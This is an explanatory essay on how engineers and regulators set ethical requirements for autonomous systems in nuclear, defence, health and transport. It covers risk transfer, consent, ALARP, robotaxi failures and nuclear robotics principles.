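# Ethical requirements for autonomous systems in nuclear, defence, health and transport, and how they are set without agreement on the right behaviour

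## What an ethical requirement for an autonomous system is

An autonomous system is a machine or software that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human supervision. Self-driving cars are the best-known example. Others include some robots that work inside nuclear plants, weapons that select their own targets, and software that makes diagnoses without a doctor. These systems can harm people or fail to help them, so somebody has to decide how the systems should treat the people they affect. Engineers write those decisions down as ethical requirements.

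Catherine Menon's *A White Paper Discussing Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) lists nuclear containment, defence, health and transport among the proposed uses of autonomous systems. The paper is about vehicles on public roads, and Menon warned that other uses would probably bring their own ethical requirements. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (2018), Menon and Rob Alexander wrote that ethical requirements "will inevitably differ" between domains, and that in many cases there is no consensus on which behaviour would be ethically appropriate.

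They state this in their opening paragraph without trying to prove it, then briefly compare road vehicles, medicine and defence. They cover nuclear work mainly through its safety standards. Later writers largely agree with them. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) note that every industry and country has its own regulations for autonomous systems, and that parts of the world may also differ in their approach to ethical requirements. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists, among the problems for regulators, the difficulty of getting government, civil society and manufacturers to agree on what ethical behaviour is appropriate. These groups may not even agree on which behaviours are in dispute and which are plainly right or wrong. These are all specialists' judgements about their own field, and none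 of them has counted how often the disagreement arises.

### What makes a system autonomous

Engineers have no single definition of autonomy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a working group of the IEEE, the international engineering body, lists three features on which there is some consensus: the system makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, humans intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. A robot on an assembly line may work alone all day, but Leahy and colleagues call it automated rather than autonomous, because the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict every decision it makes. Autonomy doesn't depend on intelligence, since even a simple machine can be autonomous if it has to make its own decisions in an unpredictable place.

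The difference matters for ethics because the designers of an autonomous system, unlike those of an automated machine, cannot decide in advance what it should do in each situation it will meet. They have to give it goals or rules that also cover situations nobody foresaw.

When a vehicle is said to "choose", Menon asks readers to understand that its developers made a choice that results in the behaviour. This reading works less well for a system that keeps learning in use. In 2018 Menon and Alexander left such systems out because they were unlikely to be feasible soon. In 2024 Leahy and colleagues included them among the systems that engineers must be able to check, both at first deployment and as their behaviour changes. The developers of a learning system still choose what it may learn and within what limits, but they have less control over any particular action.

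### From a principle to a requirement

SEBoK's *System Requirements Definition*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, describes a requirement as an agreed obligation for something to perform a function or possess a quality. LSU's *L07.03 Writing Requirements* (2026), a set of course slides on space systems, adds that a requirement has to be needed, attainable and verifiable, and that it should allow only one reading. Agreement and a single reading are both harder to achieve when the requirement is ethical.

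Rules for people can usually be read in more than one way, and this is seldom a problem, but a machine needs the meaning spelled out. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Rule 163 of the British Highway Code, under which a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. Learners spend a good part of their lessons on what such phrases mean in particular cases, and much of the driving test checks whether they read them as other drivers do.

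"Respect the patient's wishes" has the same defect. Hardly anyone would reject it, but it doesn't tell an engineer when it applies, what the machine should then do, or what would count as a failure. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable version for a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. When the robot detects that the person is lying on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call within those four minutes. The rule specifies a situation and an action, and its time limit makes it testable. A tester can stage a fall, have the user refuse help, and check whether the robot calls within four minutes.

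People can disagree about the rule once it is written in this form. Read literally, "does not assent" covers both a user who says no and one who is unconscious. Given whom the robot is for, some of the users who refuse will be confused. People can also dispute the four minutes. One question on a NASA checklist is what the worst result of doubling any tolerance in a requirement would be. Here, the result would be much worse for someone who has had a stroke than for someone who has slipped on a rug. The user, a daughter and a nurse might each have decent reasons for wanting a different rule, though all three would accept the principle. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes human values as ambiguous, pluralistic and dependent on context, and gives this as the reason they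 remain hard to build into requirements.

An ethical requirement is a statement of how a system must treat those its actions affect, precise enough to design for and to check. The target behaviour is what the system should do in a given situation, such as not calling for help when a user who has fallen refuses it. One requirement can set target behaviours for many situations.

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) notes that without a specification, it is difficult or impossible to judge whether a system functions as intended. This applies to ethical requirements too. If a requirement is vague, the developer may build to one interpretation and find out afterwards that the regulator holds another.

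Engineers used to address the legal and ethical side of a computer system as a general property of its design, and left it out when checking what the system does. Leahy and colleagues argue that this no longer works once the system makes its own decisions, because whether it behaves ethically then depends on what it decides in use. The general property has to be turned into a set of statements about behaviour. Safety engineers already do this. A target such as fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways can't be used to check a new car, because collecting the figures would mean driving unverified cars on the road for a long time. Engineers instead use the target to work out how reliable the sensors, the actuators and the control system each have to be. Leahy and colleagues find scattered work on doing the same for ethical expectations but no unified approach,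 and they call for processes and standards to fill the gap.

A set of targets also has to cover situations where the system cannot behave as preferred. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitoring program can detect the fault, but someone must already have decided whether the vehicle should brake earlier from then on, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

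### Engineering ethics and implemented ethics

Menon and Alexander distinguish engineering ethics from implemented ethics. Engineering ethics is the set of professional principles that bind the people who build the system: honesty, accuracy, rigour, and respect for the law and the public interest. Professional bodies publish these principles as codes of conduct. Implemented ethics is the set of ethical choices embodied in the system's behaviour, such as whether to prioritise a vehicle's occupants over people outside it, or how much privacy to give up for more safety. They write that there may be no consensus about what is right in implemented ethics, and they expect acceptable behaviour to vary between societies and domains.

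Honest and careful engineers can therefore build a system whose behaviour other people dispute. Suppose two teams build the care robot. Both test it thoroughly, report their failures and consult the people who will live with it. One team adopts the four-minute rule out of respect for the user's refusal. The other has its robot call for help at once, because a delay could be fatal. A reasonable person could object to either robot.

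UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports that the British engineering principles include a duty to hold the health and safety of others paramount. That duty seems to favour the immediate call, but it does not specify what the team should do when protecting one person endangers another, and it would be a stretch to read it as permission to override any adult who declines help. According to the white paper, ordinary engineering ethics is probably adequate for simple robots with well-defined safety mechanisms, but matters become more complex when the machine takes over decisions that people normally make, such as how to drive a car or fly an aircraft.

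Developers' professional conduct still matters a good deal, because they produce every test record and design document, and an outsider's confidence in the system therefore depends on their integrity. Menon and Alexander conclude that if developers follow no professional code, any argument about the safety or behaviour of their system has only weak support.

Handing a decision to a machine also changes when people make it. A driver about to crash has little time and is under great stress, and others generally don't blame the driver for a wrong choice unless there was negligence. The developer of a self-driving car makes the corresponding choice in advance, with time to think. Menon suggests that the public may therefore expect the car to react in a morally acceptable way whatever a human driver would have done, and that the engineer comes to own the risk in a way the driver did not. She gives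 no survey evidence for this, but it would help explain why matching human behaviour might not be enough.

### ALARP and the assurance case

ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is one of two ideas from safety engineering that come up whenever a British developer has to defend such choices. It is the British test for how far a safety risk must be reduced. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, explains it to its own staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Whoever is responsible for a risk weighs it against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must take the precaution unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Unlike an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, ALARP can therefore require a measure even when the sacrifice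 exceeds the benefit, and the larger the initial risk, the greater the excess may be. HSE gives two extreme examples. Nobody has to spend £1 million to save five members of staff from bruised knees, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. Some risk always remains, and HSE accepts that harm will sometimes occur even when those responsible have done everything the test requires.

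ALARP is of limited help with ethical requirements. HSE says that in most situations its staff compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice, which HSE discusses with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others until there is a consensus. A new technology may have no established good practice, in which case the firm follows whatever existing practice applies and works out the rest from first principles. Menon points out that ALARP also deals only with safety and has no mechanism for accepting more risk in return for another benefit, such as better security. Menon and Alexander add that, outside the nuclear industry, much of the guidance requires the overall risk to be ALARP but offers little on how to balance one risk against another. A developer can meet the requirement for overall risk and still have to explain why a particular group of people bears so much of the remaining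 risk.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call the document a safety case. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's (SCSC) *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) describes the argument as a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim. For the care robot, the overall claim might be that a fallen user who wants help will get it in time. The supporting claims would be that the robot detects falls, recognises assent and can reach the emergency service, each backed by test results. SCSC's definition of an assurance case refers to a system that will "operate as intended", but where behaviour is disputed, people can object to the intention even if the evidence is excellent. Menon and Alexander propose a companion document, an ethics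 case, whose top claim is that the system's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its context.

### What ethical theories would ask of a machine

Ethical theories fall into three main families. Under a consequentialist theory, an autonomous system should act to produce the best outcome, which safety engineers usually take to mean the least harm overall. Under a duty-based theory, it should follow stated rules, such as never injuring a person, even when breaking one would reduce the total harm. Under a virtue-based theory, it should act as a person of good character would in its place.

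Menon and Alexander find that the consequentialist approach fits well with existing safety criteria but leaves out consent and who is responsible for a risk. They think rules are conceptually simpler to program, but the developer needs one for every situation the system may meet. They present virtue ethics narrowly, in terms of self-sacrifice, and so conclude that a virtuous military system would be of questionable use. But courage, honesty and kindness are virtues too, and a care robot would have more occasion to show the last two.

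A developer who adopts one of these theories still has to work out how the system should behave. A consequentialist has to estimate the harm done by a delayed call and by an unwanted one, and a believer in duties has to decide whether the duty of care outweighs the duty to respect a refusal. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to program ethical reasoning, concludes that no single classical theory captures human morality and that even experts can rationally disagree about a dilemma.

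Anyone who has to write these requirements faces two questions. Why do the requirements differ so much between nuclear, defence, health and transport when the principles behind them are much the same? And what can a developer or regulator do when the system needs a target behaviour and the people it affects do not agree on one?

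## Why the same behaviour is judged differently in different domains

Most people would apply the same moral principles to a car, a surgical robot and a weapon, yet expect different behaviour from each. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) found no consensus on which ethical theory suits any particular domain, and suggested working out an ethics for each domain as a step towards machines that behave ethically. Much of the difference in expected behaviour comes from facts about the machine's situation, such as who could get hurt, whether they agreed to the risk, and what would happen without the machine. A developer can establish most of these facts without first settling questions of moral theory.

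### Who bears the risk and who benefits

A surgical patient bears nearly all of the risk and receives nearly all of the benefit. If a robot is slightly more likely than a surgeon to cause bleeding but leaves a smaller wound, the patient can weigh one against the other. Menon and Alexander find that medical dilemmas tend to take this form. An autonomous car, however, benefits its passenger while putting others, such as cyclists, at risk. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) argues that whoever operates the car has introduced the risk, and so may have a moral and possibly legal duty to absorb most of the harm in a collision with a pedestrian or a bicycle. Autonomous weapons separate risk from benefit even further. Nallur identifies their main advantage as keeping the deploying side's troops out of harm's way, which does not protect civilians near the target.

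Even ordinary driving shifts risk from some people to others. Menon and Alexander discuss a car that positions itself closer to a small car than to a truck, as a human driver might do without thinking. This protects the people in the truck and the car's own passengers, who would be hurt less by hitting the small car, but it puts the people in the small car in more danger.

This is risk transfer, which means moving risk from some people to others. Menon and Alexander hold that a developer must justify it explicitly, however much the total risk falls. Suppose 100 people die each year on a town's roads, 80 in cars and 20 on foot, and autonomous cars halve the total. If the 50 who still die are 30 occupants and 20 pedestrians, neither group is worse off, although the pedestrians' share has doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. If they are 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians, ten more pedestrians die each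 year than before. Menon and Alexander would want a justification in both cases, because they count an increase in a group's share of the risk as a transfer, as well as an increase in the amount. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) report a European Commission recommendation that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm than before, even if the total falls. This would rule out only the case with 30 pedestrian deaths.

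A consequentialist can reply that 50 fewer people die each year, and that anyone who didn't know whether they would be walking or riding would choose the lower total. This is a good reply for most people, who do both and would mostly gain over a lifetime. It fails for people who seldom ride, or whom the car's sensors detect badly, since they take the extra risk and get little of the improvement. Koopman and Widen imagine an extreme version in which road deaths fall by half but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They admit that such a neat pattern is unlikely, but it is hard to believe that the public would accept it, and the number of deaths alone can't explain why.

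Menon and Alexander compare risk transfer with compulsory vaccination. A vaccination programme lowers the population's mortality, but the vaccine harms a small number of vulnerable people, who then bear a larger share of the remaining risk. Menon also mentions adding fluoride to the water supply. These examples show that societies sometimes accept risk transfer to lower the total risk.

The comparison is weak in several places, however. Most people who take the small risk of a vaccine also get its protection, whereas a pedestrian put at risk by someone else's taxi benefits only if the streets become safer for pedestrians too. A doctor can sometimes identify a patient who would react badly and withhold the vaccine, but nobody can exempt a pedestrian from traffic. Vaccines are also not designed to harm a particular kind of person. Menon and Alexander's own example is a car that has fewer collisions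 but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting one, so the developer has chosen the victims. Vaccination is more like another of Menon's cases, a car whose sensors fail to detect certain pedestrians. Even then, once the developer knows which pedestrians the sensors miss, leaving the sensors unchanged becomes a choice.

### Consent and training

Soldiers know that their work is dangerous, and armies train them for it. According to Menon, the defence sector justifies operational risk to soldiers by arguing that civilians would face more risk without the operation. She proposes that developers of road vehicles could similarly justify a greater risk to pedestrians if the risk to other drivers fell by at least as much. The developers would have to include this trade-off in the safety case and make it clear to everyone with a stake in it.

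Menon's proposal conflicts with the European recommendation, and the comparison with soldiers does little to support it. Pedestrians have not volunteered to protect motorists the way soldiers volunteer to protect civilians, and telling them about the extra risk does not secure their agreement. Menon herself points out that even a passenger who knew every decision the car would make could not consent on behalf of the people outside it.

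Monkhouse, in *Automotive and defence can learn from each other*, says that people who work with military vehicles have usually had extensive training, while robotaxi users need hardly any. A military developer can therefore rely on the crew to keep clear of a vehicle that is behaving oddly, but a robotaxi developer has to assume that a child might walk up to one.

Consent is incomplete even where it looks most secure. Menon and Alexander note that civilians in a war zone may not know that autonomous systems are in use. They think that people exposed to medical systems, like those exposed to cars and trains, are often unaware of the principles that govern the machine's behaviour. A patient may sign a consent form for robotic surgery without knowing what the robot does when it loses track of an artery.

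### The baseline

The baseline is what would happen without the system. Either a human would do the task or nobody would. On the roads there is nearly always a human driver to compare with, but the comparison has to be like for like, because Koopman and Widen note that deaths per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road are about five times those on its safest.

In medicine, the alternative to an autonomous system may be no clinician. Menon and Alexander give the example of a remote region without enough qualified clinicians, where a diagnostic system would not replace anyone. Suppose the system misses one tumour in ten and a specialist misses one in twenty. A teaching hospital would be wrong to replace its specialists with the system, but the system could save many lives where nobody examines the scans. The alternative can also differ between users of the same machine. Monkhouse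 suggests that the risks of a robotaxi might be justified for someone having a heart attack who takes one to hospital instead of waiting for an ambulance. In nuclear work, the alternative to using a robot may be exposing a person to radiation or leaving waste where it is.

An autonomous system can change the baseline it is judged against. Menon and Alexander warn that clinicians may lose their skills once a machine makes the diagnoses. The machine would then look better each year by comparison, even if it had not improved. They also report an argument that autonomous weapons weaken the public's reluctance to support military action that costs soldiers' lives. If a government would not have sent soldiers, the right comparison is with no attack at all, so "better than a soldier" is a doubtful test. Weaker public reluctance might also make governments readier to fight for humanitarian reasons,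 so the argument doesn't settle whether the weapons do more harm than good.

### Purpose and reversibility

When a car kills someone, something has gone wrong, whereas a weapon that kills its intended target has worked as designed. Requirements for a weapon therefore have to specify whom it may harm, and minimising all harm would make no sense as the only rule. A surgical robot also injures people by design, but it does so to benefit the patient.

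The boundary is less clear for a car that chooses what to hit. Lin argues that software which selects one kind of vehicle for a collision resembles a military targeting algorithm. The blog post *Yikes* similarly argues that even if the emergency was an accident, the impact would not be if programmers had told the car what to strike. Koopman and Widen describe a design that avoids this problem. Once the car is likely to hurt someone, it may manoeuvre to reduce the harm but may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that this is probably not the best rule by utilitarian standards, but defend it as workable until people agree on a better one. Someone who thinks that deliberately killing a bystander is no worse than failing to save a passenger would have little reason to accept it.

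It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. A clinician can repeat a doubtful test, although Menon and Alexander point out that false alarms may lead to harmful procedures in the meantime. Nobody can recall a shot or reattach most of what a surgeon removes. A robot arm can put a container back down but cannot gather what has leaked from it. The case for making a machine wait and ask a person is strong when its action is irreversible, unless waiting also does irreversible harm.

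### Who owns the risk, and which law already applies

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that accountability moves from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators, and to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. These parties may be accountable without deserving blame. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) sets two conditions for moral responsibility: a person must have had relevant control over the action, and must have understood it and its likely consequences. With a self-driving car, it's possible that nobody meets both, which would leave a gap in responsibility. The paper finds a narrower gap with software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because a doctor makes the final decision. That gap can widen if busy doctors come to rely on the software.

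A court can make a manufacturer pay for harm even when nobody is morally to blame, and this probably affects how the machine behaves. A company that is liable for collisions has a reason to prefer a car that stops too often, since a blocked street mostly inconveniences other people.

The machine also takes over a task that the law already regulates. Koopman and Widen want to hold a computer driver to the same negligence standard as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible. They do not accept a good safety record as a defence, because a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If the same approach applied elsewhere, machines in each domain would have different duties. A surgeon has to obtain consent and keep medical information private, a soldier has to obey the law of armed conflict, and nuclear operators work to standards that emphasise balancing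 individual risks against each other.

### Whether calm decisions deserve a higher standard

Menon, drawing on Lin, suggests that the public may expect more of a machine because its developers had time to think. Lin goes further and argues that programmers have a responsibility to decide better than, say, a driver who is startled by a small animal, swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family.

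This assumes that the driver's main problem was a lack of time. But Lin's own analysis of a deer on the road depends on many facts about the moment, such as how wet the surface is, whether a truck is following closely, how many people are in the car, and what is coming the other way. The programmer has months to think but knows none of these facts. The car may sense some of them, but Lin wrote that the sensors of the time could not determine many of them.

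Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that later examines the particular circumstances may find that he was not culpable. The German commission concluded that nobody can readily turn such judgements into general rules in advance, and so nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Burton and colleagues agree that manufacturers cannot foresee every combination of factors that might affect whether an action is permissible.

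Recent experience supports them. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how the driverless taxis of Waymo, which is expanding to at least 15 American cities, keep meeting situations for which they have no set response. During a fire near Redwood City, California, police told drivers to leave a motorway by driving against the normal direction of traffic. According to Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine*, an Italian report on an investigation by the news site TechCrunch, one Waymo could not do this and obstructed the traffic. The company had to call 911 and ask officers to drive it away. Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, reports the opposite error in San Francisco, where a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Making the cars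 bolder or more cautious in general would not have fixed both errors.

The objection defeats the idea that programmers should get every case right because they had time. It is less effective against the more modest claim that they should have prepared well for foreseeable kinds of situation, such as fires and police roadblocks, even if no one can predict a particular one. Burton and colleagues suggest using the time to run difficult cases in simulation, with a team that includes engineers, people with experience of the setting and possibly lawyers. The team compares its judgements with wider moral principles and with what is technically feasible, and revises whichever seems wrong until they fit together. They take this method, reflective equilibrium, from the philosopher John Rawls.

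Manufacturers also have less excuse for not knowing about a problem once it has caused a failure. Unlike one driver's panic, a design decision is repeated in every car that runs the same software, and the manufacturer can learn from each failure. The German commission expects manufacturers to keep observing and improving systems they have already delivered. The chance to learn from failures is a better reason for a high standard than the designer's calmness, because it doesn't assume that the designer knew the case beforehand. *Yikes* objects that the stricter standard may be unfair and could delay deployment. Delay would lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace, so how much safer they are should affect how strict the standard is.

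The argument that designers have time to think calmly, while people must react, applies mainly to driving and combat, where people have to act in seconds. Surgeons plan most operations in advance, although they must react quickly to a sudden haemorrhage, and a nuclear technician can often stop work and consult someone. When there is time to plan or consult, designers have little more time than the surgeon or technician and know less about the particular case.

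### "Stop when unsure" in four domains

The illustration below compares imagined machines that all stop when they are unsure. Only the car has a public record to draw on.

If an autonomous car in traffic continues, it may hit whatever it has failed to identify. If it stops, it endangers the people behind it and anyone who needs the road. Lin notes that hard braking can be dangerous on a wet surface or with another vehicle close behind. Koopman and Widen give an example based on a real robotaxi crash, in which a car turning across oncoming traffic detected that its plan had failed and stopped in an oncoming vehicle's path. The collision injured several people.

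A stop that is reasonable for one car can also be harmful when a whole fleet does it. During a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat such signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before going on. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to clear if the company handles each car separately. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company promised to improve the software's handling of power cuts. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility of hundreds of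 frozen cars in an earthquake, flood or fire. Libero reports at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to move a Waymo themselves, including one during a mass shooting in Austin, where ambulances needed to get past.

A manipulator holding contaminated material could drop or crush the container if it continues, which would expose workers and, in a bad case, people outside the site. Stopping usually harms nobody if the arm keeps its grip and the material stays behind shielding. But stopping puts workers at risk if the container is already leaking or someone has to go in to free the arm.

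A surgical robot in mid-procedure puts the same person at risk whether it continues or stops. If it continues, it may cut the wrong tissue, and if it stops, the patient lies under anaesthetic with an open wound. Stopping is sensible when a surgeon is ready to take over. In a remote clinic with no surgeon, the robot would need a way to close the wound or control the bleeding before stopping.

If an armed system fires on an uncertain target, it may kill a civilian or a soldier on its own side, and nobody can reverse that. If it holds fire and the target is hostile, the people it was protecting may die. Most people still consider holding fire the better default, because the system would cause the death in the first case and only fail to prevent it in the second, and because the civilian never accepted any of the risk.

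"Stop" is therefore too vague for a requirement in any of these domains. The German commission requires cars to reach a "safe condition" without human help in an emergency, and called for a common definition of that condition. The table shows the typical position in each domain, with road vehicles representing transport.

| Factor | Nuclear | Defence | Health | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk and who benefits | Site workers bear most of it; the wider public benefits from the work | People near the target bear much of it; the deploying side benefits | The patient bears most of it and benefits | Other road users bear part of it; passengers get the journey |
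| Consent and training | Workers have training; neighbours have seldom agreed individually | Soldiers have training; civilians may not know the system is there | Patients agree to treatment, often without knowing the machine's rules | Passengers choose the ride; people outside do not |
| Baseline | A person exposed to radiation, or work left undone | A soldier under stress, or no attack | A clinician, or no care | A human driver |
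| Purpose or side effect | Harm is a side effect | Harm to the target is the purpose; harm to civilians is a side effect | Surgery injures in order to heal; other harm is a side effect | Harm is a side effect |
| Reversibility | An arm can put an object down but cannot gather up a leak | Nobody can recall a shot | Clinicians can repeat a test but cannot undo most surgery | A car can set off again but cannot undo a collision |
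| Who owns the risk | Mainly the site operator | Commanders and the state, with the developer's share in dispute | Clinician, hospital and manufacturer | Moves from the driver to the manufacturer and operator |
| Law that already binds the human | Nuclear safety law | Law of armed conflict | Consent, confidentiality and standards of care | Traffic law and negligence |

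## Robots in nuclear facilities

Nuclear sites keep radioactive material behind a series of barriers, which engineers call containment. In a power station these include the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel reactor vessel and the reactor building. In a laboratory or waste plant the barrier may be a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall so that a worker can handle the contents without touching them or breathing them in. Some kinds of radiation still pass through the gloves. Containment protects people outside, but somebody still has to inspect, repair and eventually dismantle what is inside.

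Robots can take over part of this work. They carry cameras and radiation meters into rooms where a person could stay only briefly. They also handle material in gloveboxes, sort and repack old waste, and help with decommissioning, which means dismantling a closed facility and removing its radioactive material. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, names autonomous surveying of sites under clean-up as one way AI could reduce harm to workers.

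People still control many of these machines remotely. In April 2025 the Tokyo Electric Power Company used a remotely operated telescopic device to take a sample of melted fuel from Unit 2 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, one of three reactors there that melted down in 2011. The device reached inside the containment vessel, where no person could safely work, and removed less than a gram of the estimated 880 tonnes of debris in the three reactors. It reduced workers' exposure to radiation but did not eliminate it, because crews in protective clothing still had to prepare the equipment just outside the vessel. Opening the vessel could also let contaminated dust escape and put people who live nearby at risk, but leaving the fuel in a damaged building is dangerous for them too.

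### Three principles of radiation protection

Most countries base their rules on three principles from the International Commission on Radiological Protection. Justification means that an activity which exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm. Optimisation means keeping exposures as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social circumstances. Dose limits cap each person's exposure. In Britain the limit is normally 20 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year for an adult worker and 1 mSv for a member of the public, not counting natural radiation and medical treatment.

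Justification and optimisation are partly about totals, whereas dose limits protect individuals from bearing too much of the total. Suppose a robot cuts a ten-person team's combined dose from 100 mSv a year to 40, but one technician has to keep going in to repair it and receives 25 of the 40. The arrangement is still illegal because that technician's dose exceeds the individual limit. Road traffic has no equivalent limit on individual risk, which is one reason transfers of risk between drivers and pedestrians are so hard to settle.

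Government decides whether a type of nuclear activity is justified, and the law sets limits on radiation doses. The site operator then has to work out how far below those limits it can reasonably keep doses. Robot designers mostly have to deal with this last task, called optimisation.

### How ONR applies ALARP

British nuclear operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), reduces this test to asking what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do it. Whether the operator can afford the measure doesn't matter. ONR expects operators to start from the safest option and to prefer removing a hazard to controlling it.

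The law does not define "grossly disproportionate", but the guide gives some indicative figures. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested that a measure's cost could reach three times its benefit where workers are at risk. For the public, he suggested about twice the benefit when the risk is low and about ten times when it is higher. On those figures, an operator might have to spend up to £300,000 to avert £100,000 worth of harm to workers, and up to £1 million to avert the same harm to the public when the risk is higher. ONR does not let operators rely on such calculations alone.

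ONR also judges whether society should tolerate a risk at all, using nine numerical targets, each with an upper and a lower level. A risk above the upper level is unacceptable, and the plant may have to stop running, even if the operator has passed the ALARP test by taking every reasonably practicable precaution. ONR will not usually press for improvements when a risk is below the lower level, but the operator still has a legal duty to make reasonable ones.

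The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), like the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), mainly checks precautions against familiar risks by comparing them with good practice. When the risks are novel, as with autonomous robots, good practice is only a starting point, and the operator has to set out the options it considered and explain its choice.

### Letting one risk rise so that another falls

Croft (2021), in *Examples of ALARA/ALARP in the UK nuclear sector*, lists three balances of risk from an earlier edition of ONR's guide: risks to the public against risks to workers, conventional risks such as falls against radiological ones, and immediate risks against longer-term ones. Under the current edition, operators should still consider all three and should also check whether a safety measure creates a new risk, for example by activating when nothing is wrong.

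How risk changes over time matters most in decommissioning, because taking apart an old building can disturb material that has lain still for decades, so the risk may rise before it falls. ONR accepts this if the operator has compared the extra risk with the risk of doing nothing, looked at the alternatives, and kept the rise as small and as short as it can. It doesn't generally accept a high risk just because the risk will be brief.

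An invented example shows how the balances interact. An ageing store holds radioactive sludge, and a leak would give 10,000 neighbours 2 mSv each, a collective dose (dose times number of people) of 20,000 person-mSv. The operator can send in 20 workers now, at 10 mSv each, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a leak. It can wait 30 years for natural decay to halve the workers' dose, with about a 3 per cent chance of a leak over the whole period. Or it can use an autonomous robot now, which cuts the workers' combined dose to 40 person-mSv but has a 1 in 200 chance of dropping something and causing a leak.

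| Option | Workers' dose (person-mSv) | Public's expected dose (person-mSv) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers now | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Workers in 30 years | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Robot now | 40 | 100 | 140 |

Waiting gives the worst result, even though it halves the dose to workers. The robot has the lowest total, but partly because it moves risk from trained employees to neighbours, whose expected dose is five times what it would be if workers did the job now. An operator who looked only at the total would choose the robot, but one who thinks the public should not take on risk to protect people paid to do the work might send in the workers, or build a second barrier around the store before using the robot. If the barrier cut the robot's chance of causing a leak to 1 in 1,000, the neighbours would be no worse off than if workers did the job, and most of the objection would disappear.

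These totals depend on the disputable assumptions that a tiny dose to each of thousands of people is as bad as larger doses to a few, and that a small chance of a serious leak is as bad as a small harm that is certain. The 1 in 200 figure would also be hard to defend for a real autonomous robot, because engineers have no established way to calculate it.

### The RAIN principles

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper for the RAIN Hub, a British research programme on nuclear robotics. Three of its six authors worked at ONR. The paper covers hazardous environments in general and assumes that any harm will probably affect the workers who use the robot.

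Luckcuck and colleagues' most unusual recommendation is that a hazard assessment, in which engineers list what could go wrong, should include ethical hazards. The term comes from a British standard on robot ethics, where it means a potential source of harm to psychological, social or environmental well-being. Loss of employment, loss of privacy and misplaced trust in the machine all count, even if nobody is physically hurt. The researchers want developers to find these hazards early, because they are harder to remove once the robot is finished, and to repeat the assessment whenever the task, the users or the equipment changes.

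Several of the principles concern the workforce. Operators should first automate the tasks that harm people, even when automating something else would be cheaper. Developers should consult front-line workers about which tasks to hand over, and study how those workers do the job safely, since actual practice may differ from the written procedure. A robot's monitoring must not become surveillance of the people around it, and developers must be able to prove that it hasn't. This could be difficult in a nuclear plant, because a robot that maps radiation while people are in the room also records where they stood and for how long. Operators could use that record to discipline workers as well as to protect them.

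Luckcuck and colleagues also recommend starting with remote control and handing decisions to the robot in small steps, keeping remote control as a backup. If developers use a component whose behaviour is hard to predict, such as a machine-learning system, a simpler program should check its output and block anything outside agreed limits. The robot should generally not keep learning while in use. People must be able to remove it, or reach it safely, after it fails, because a robot stuck in a contaminated cell may expose workers to the radiation it was meant to protect them from.

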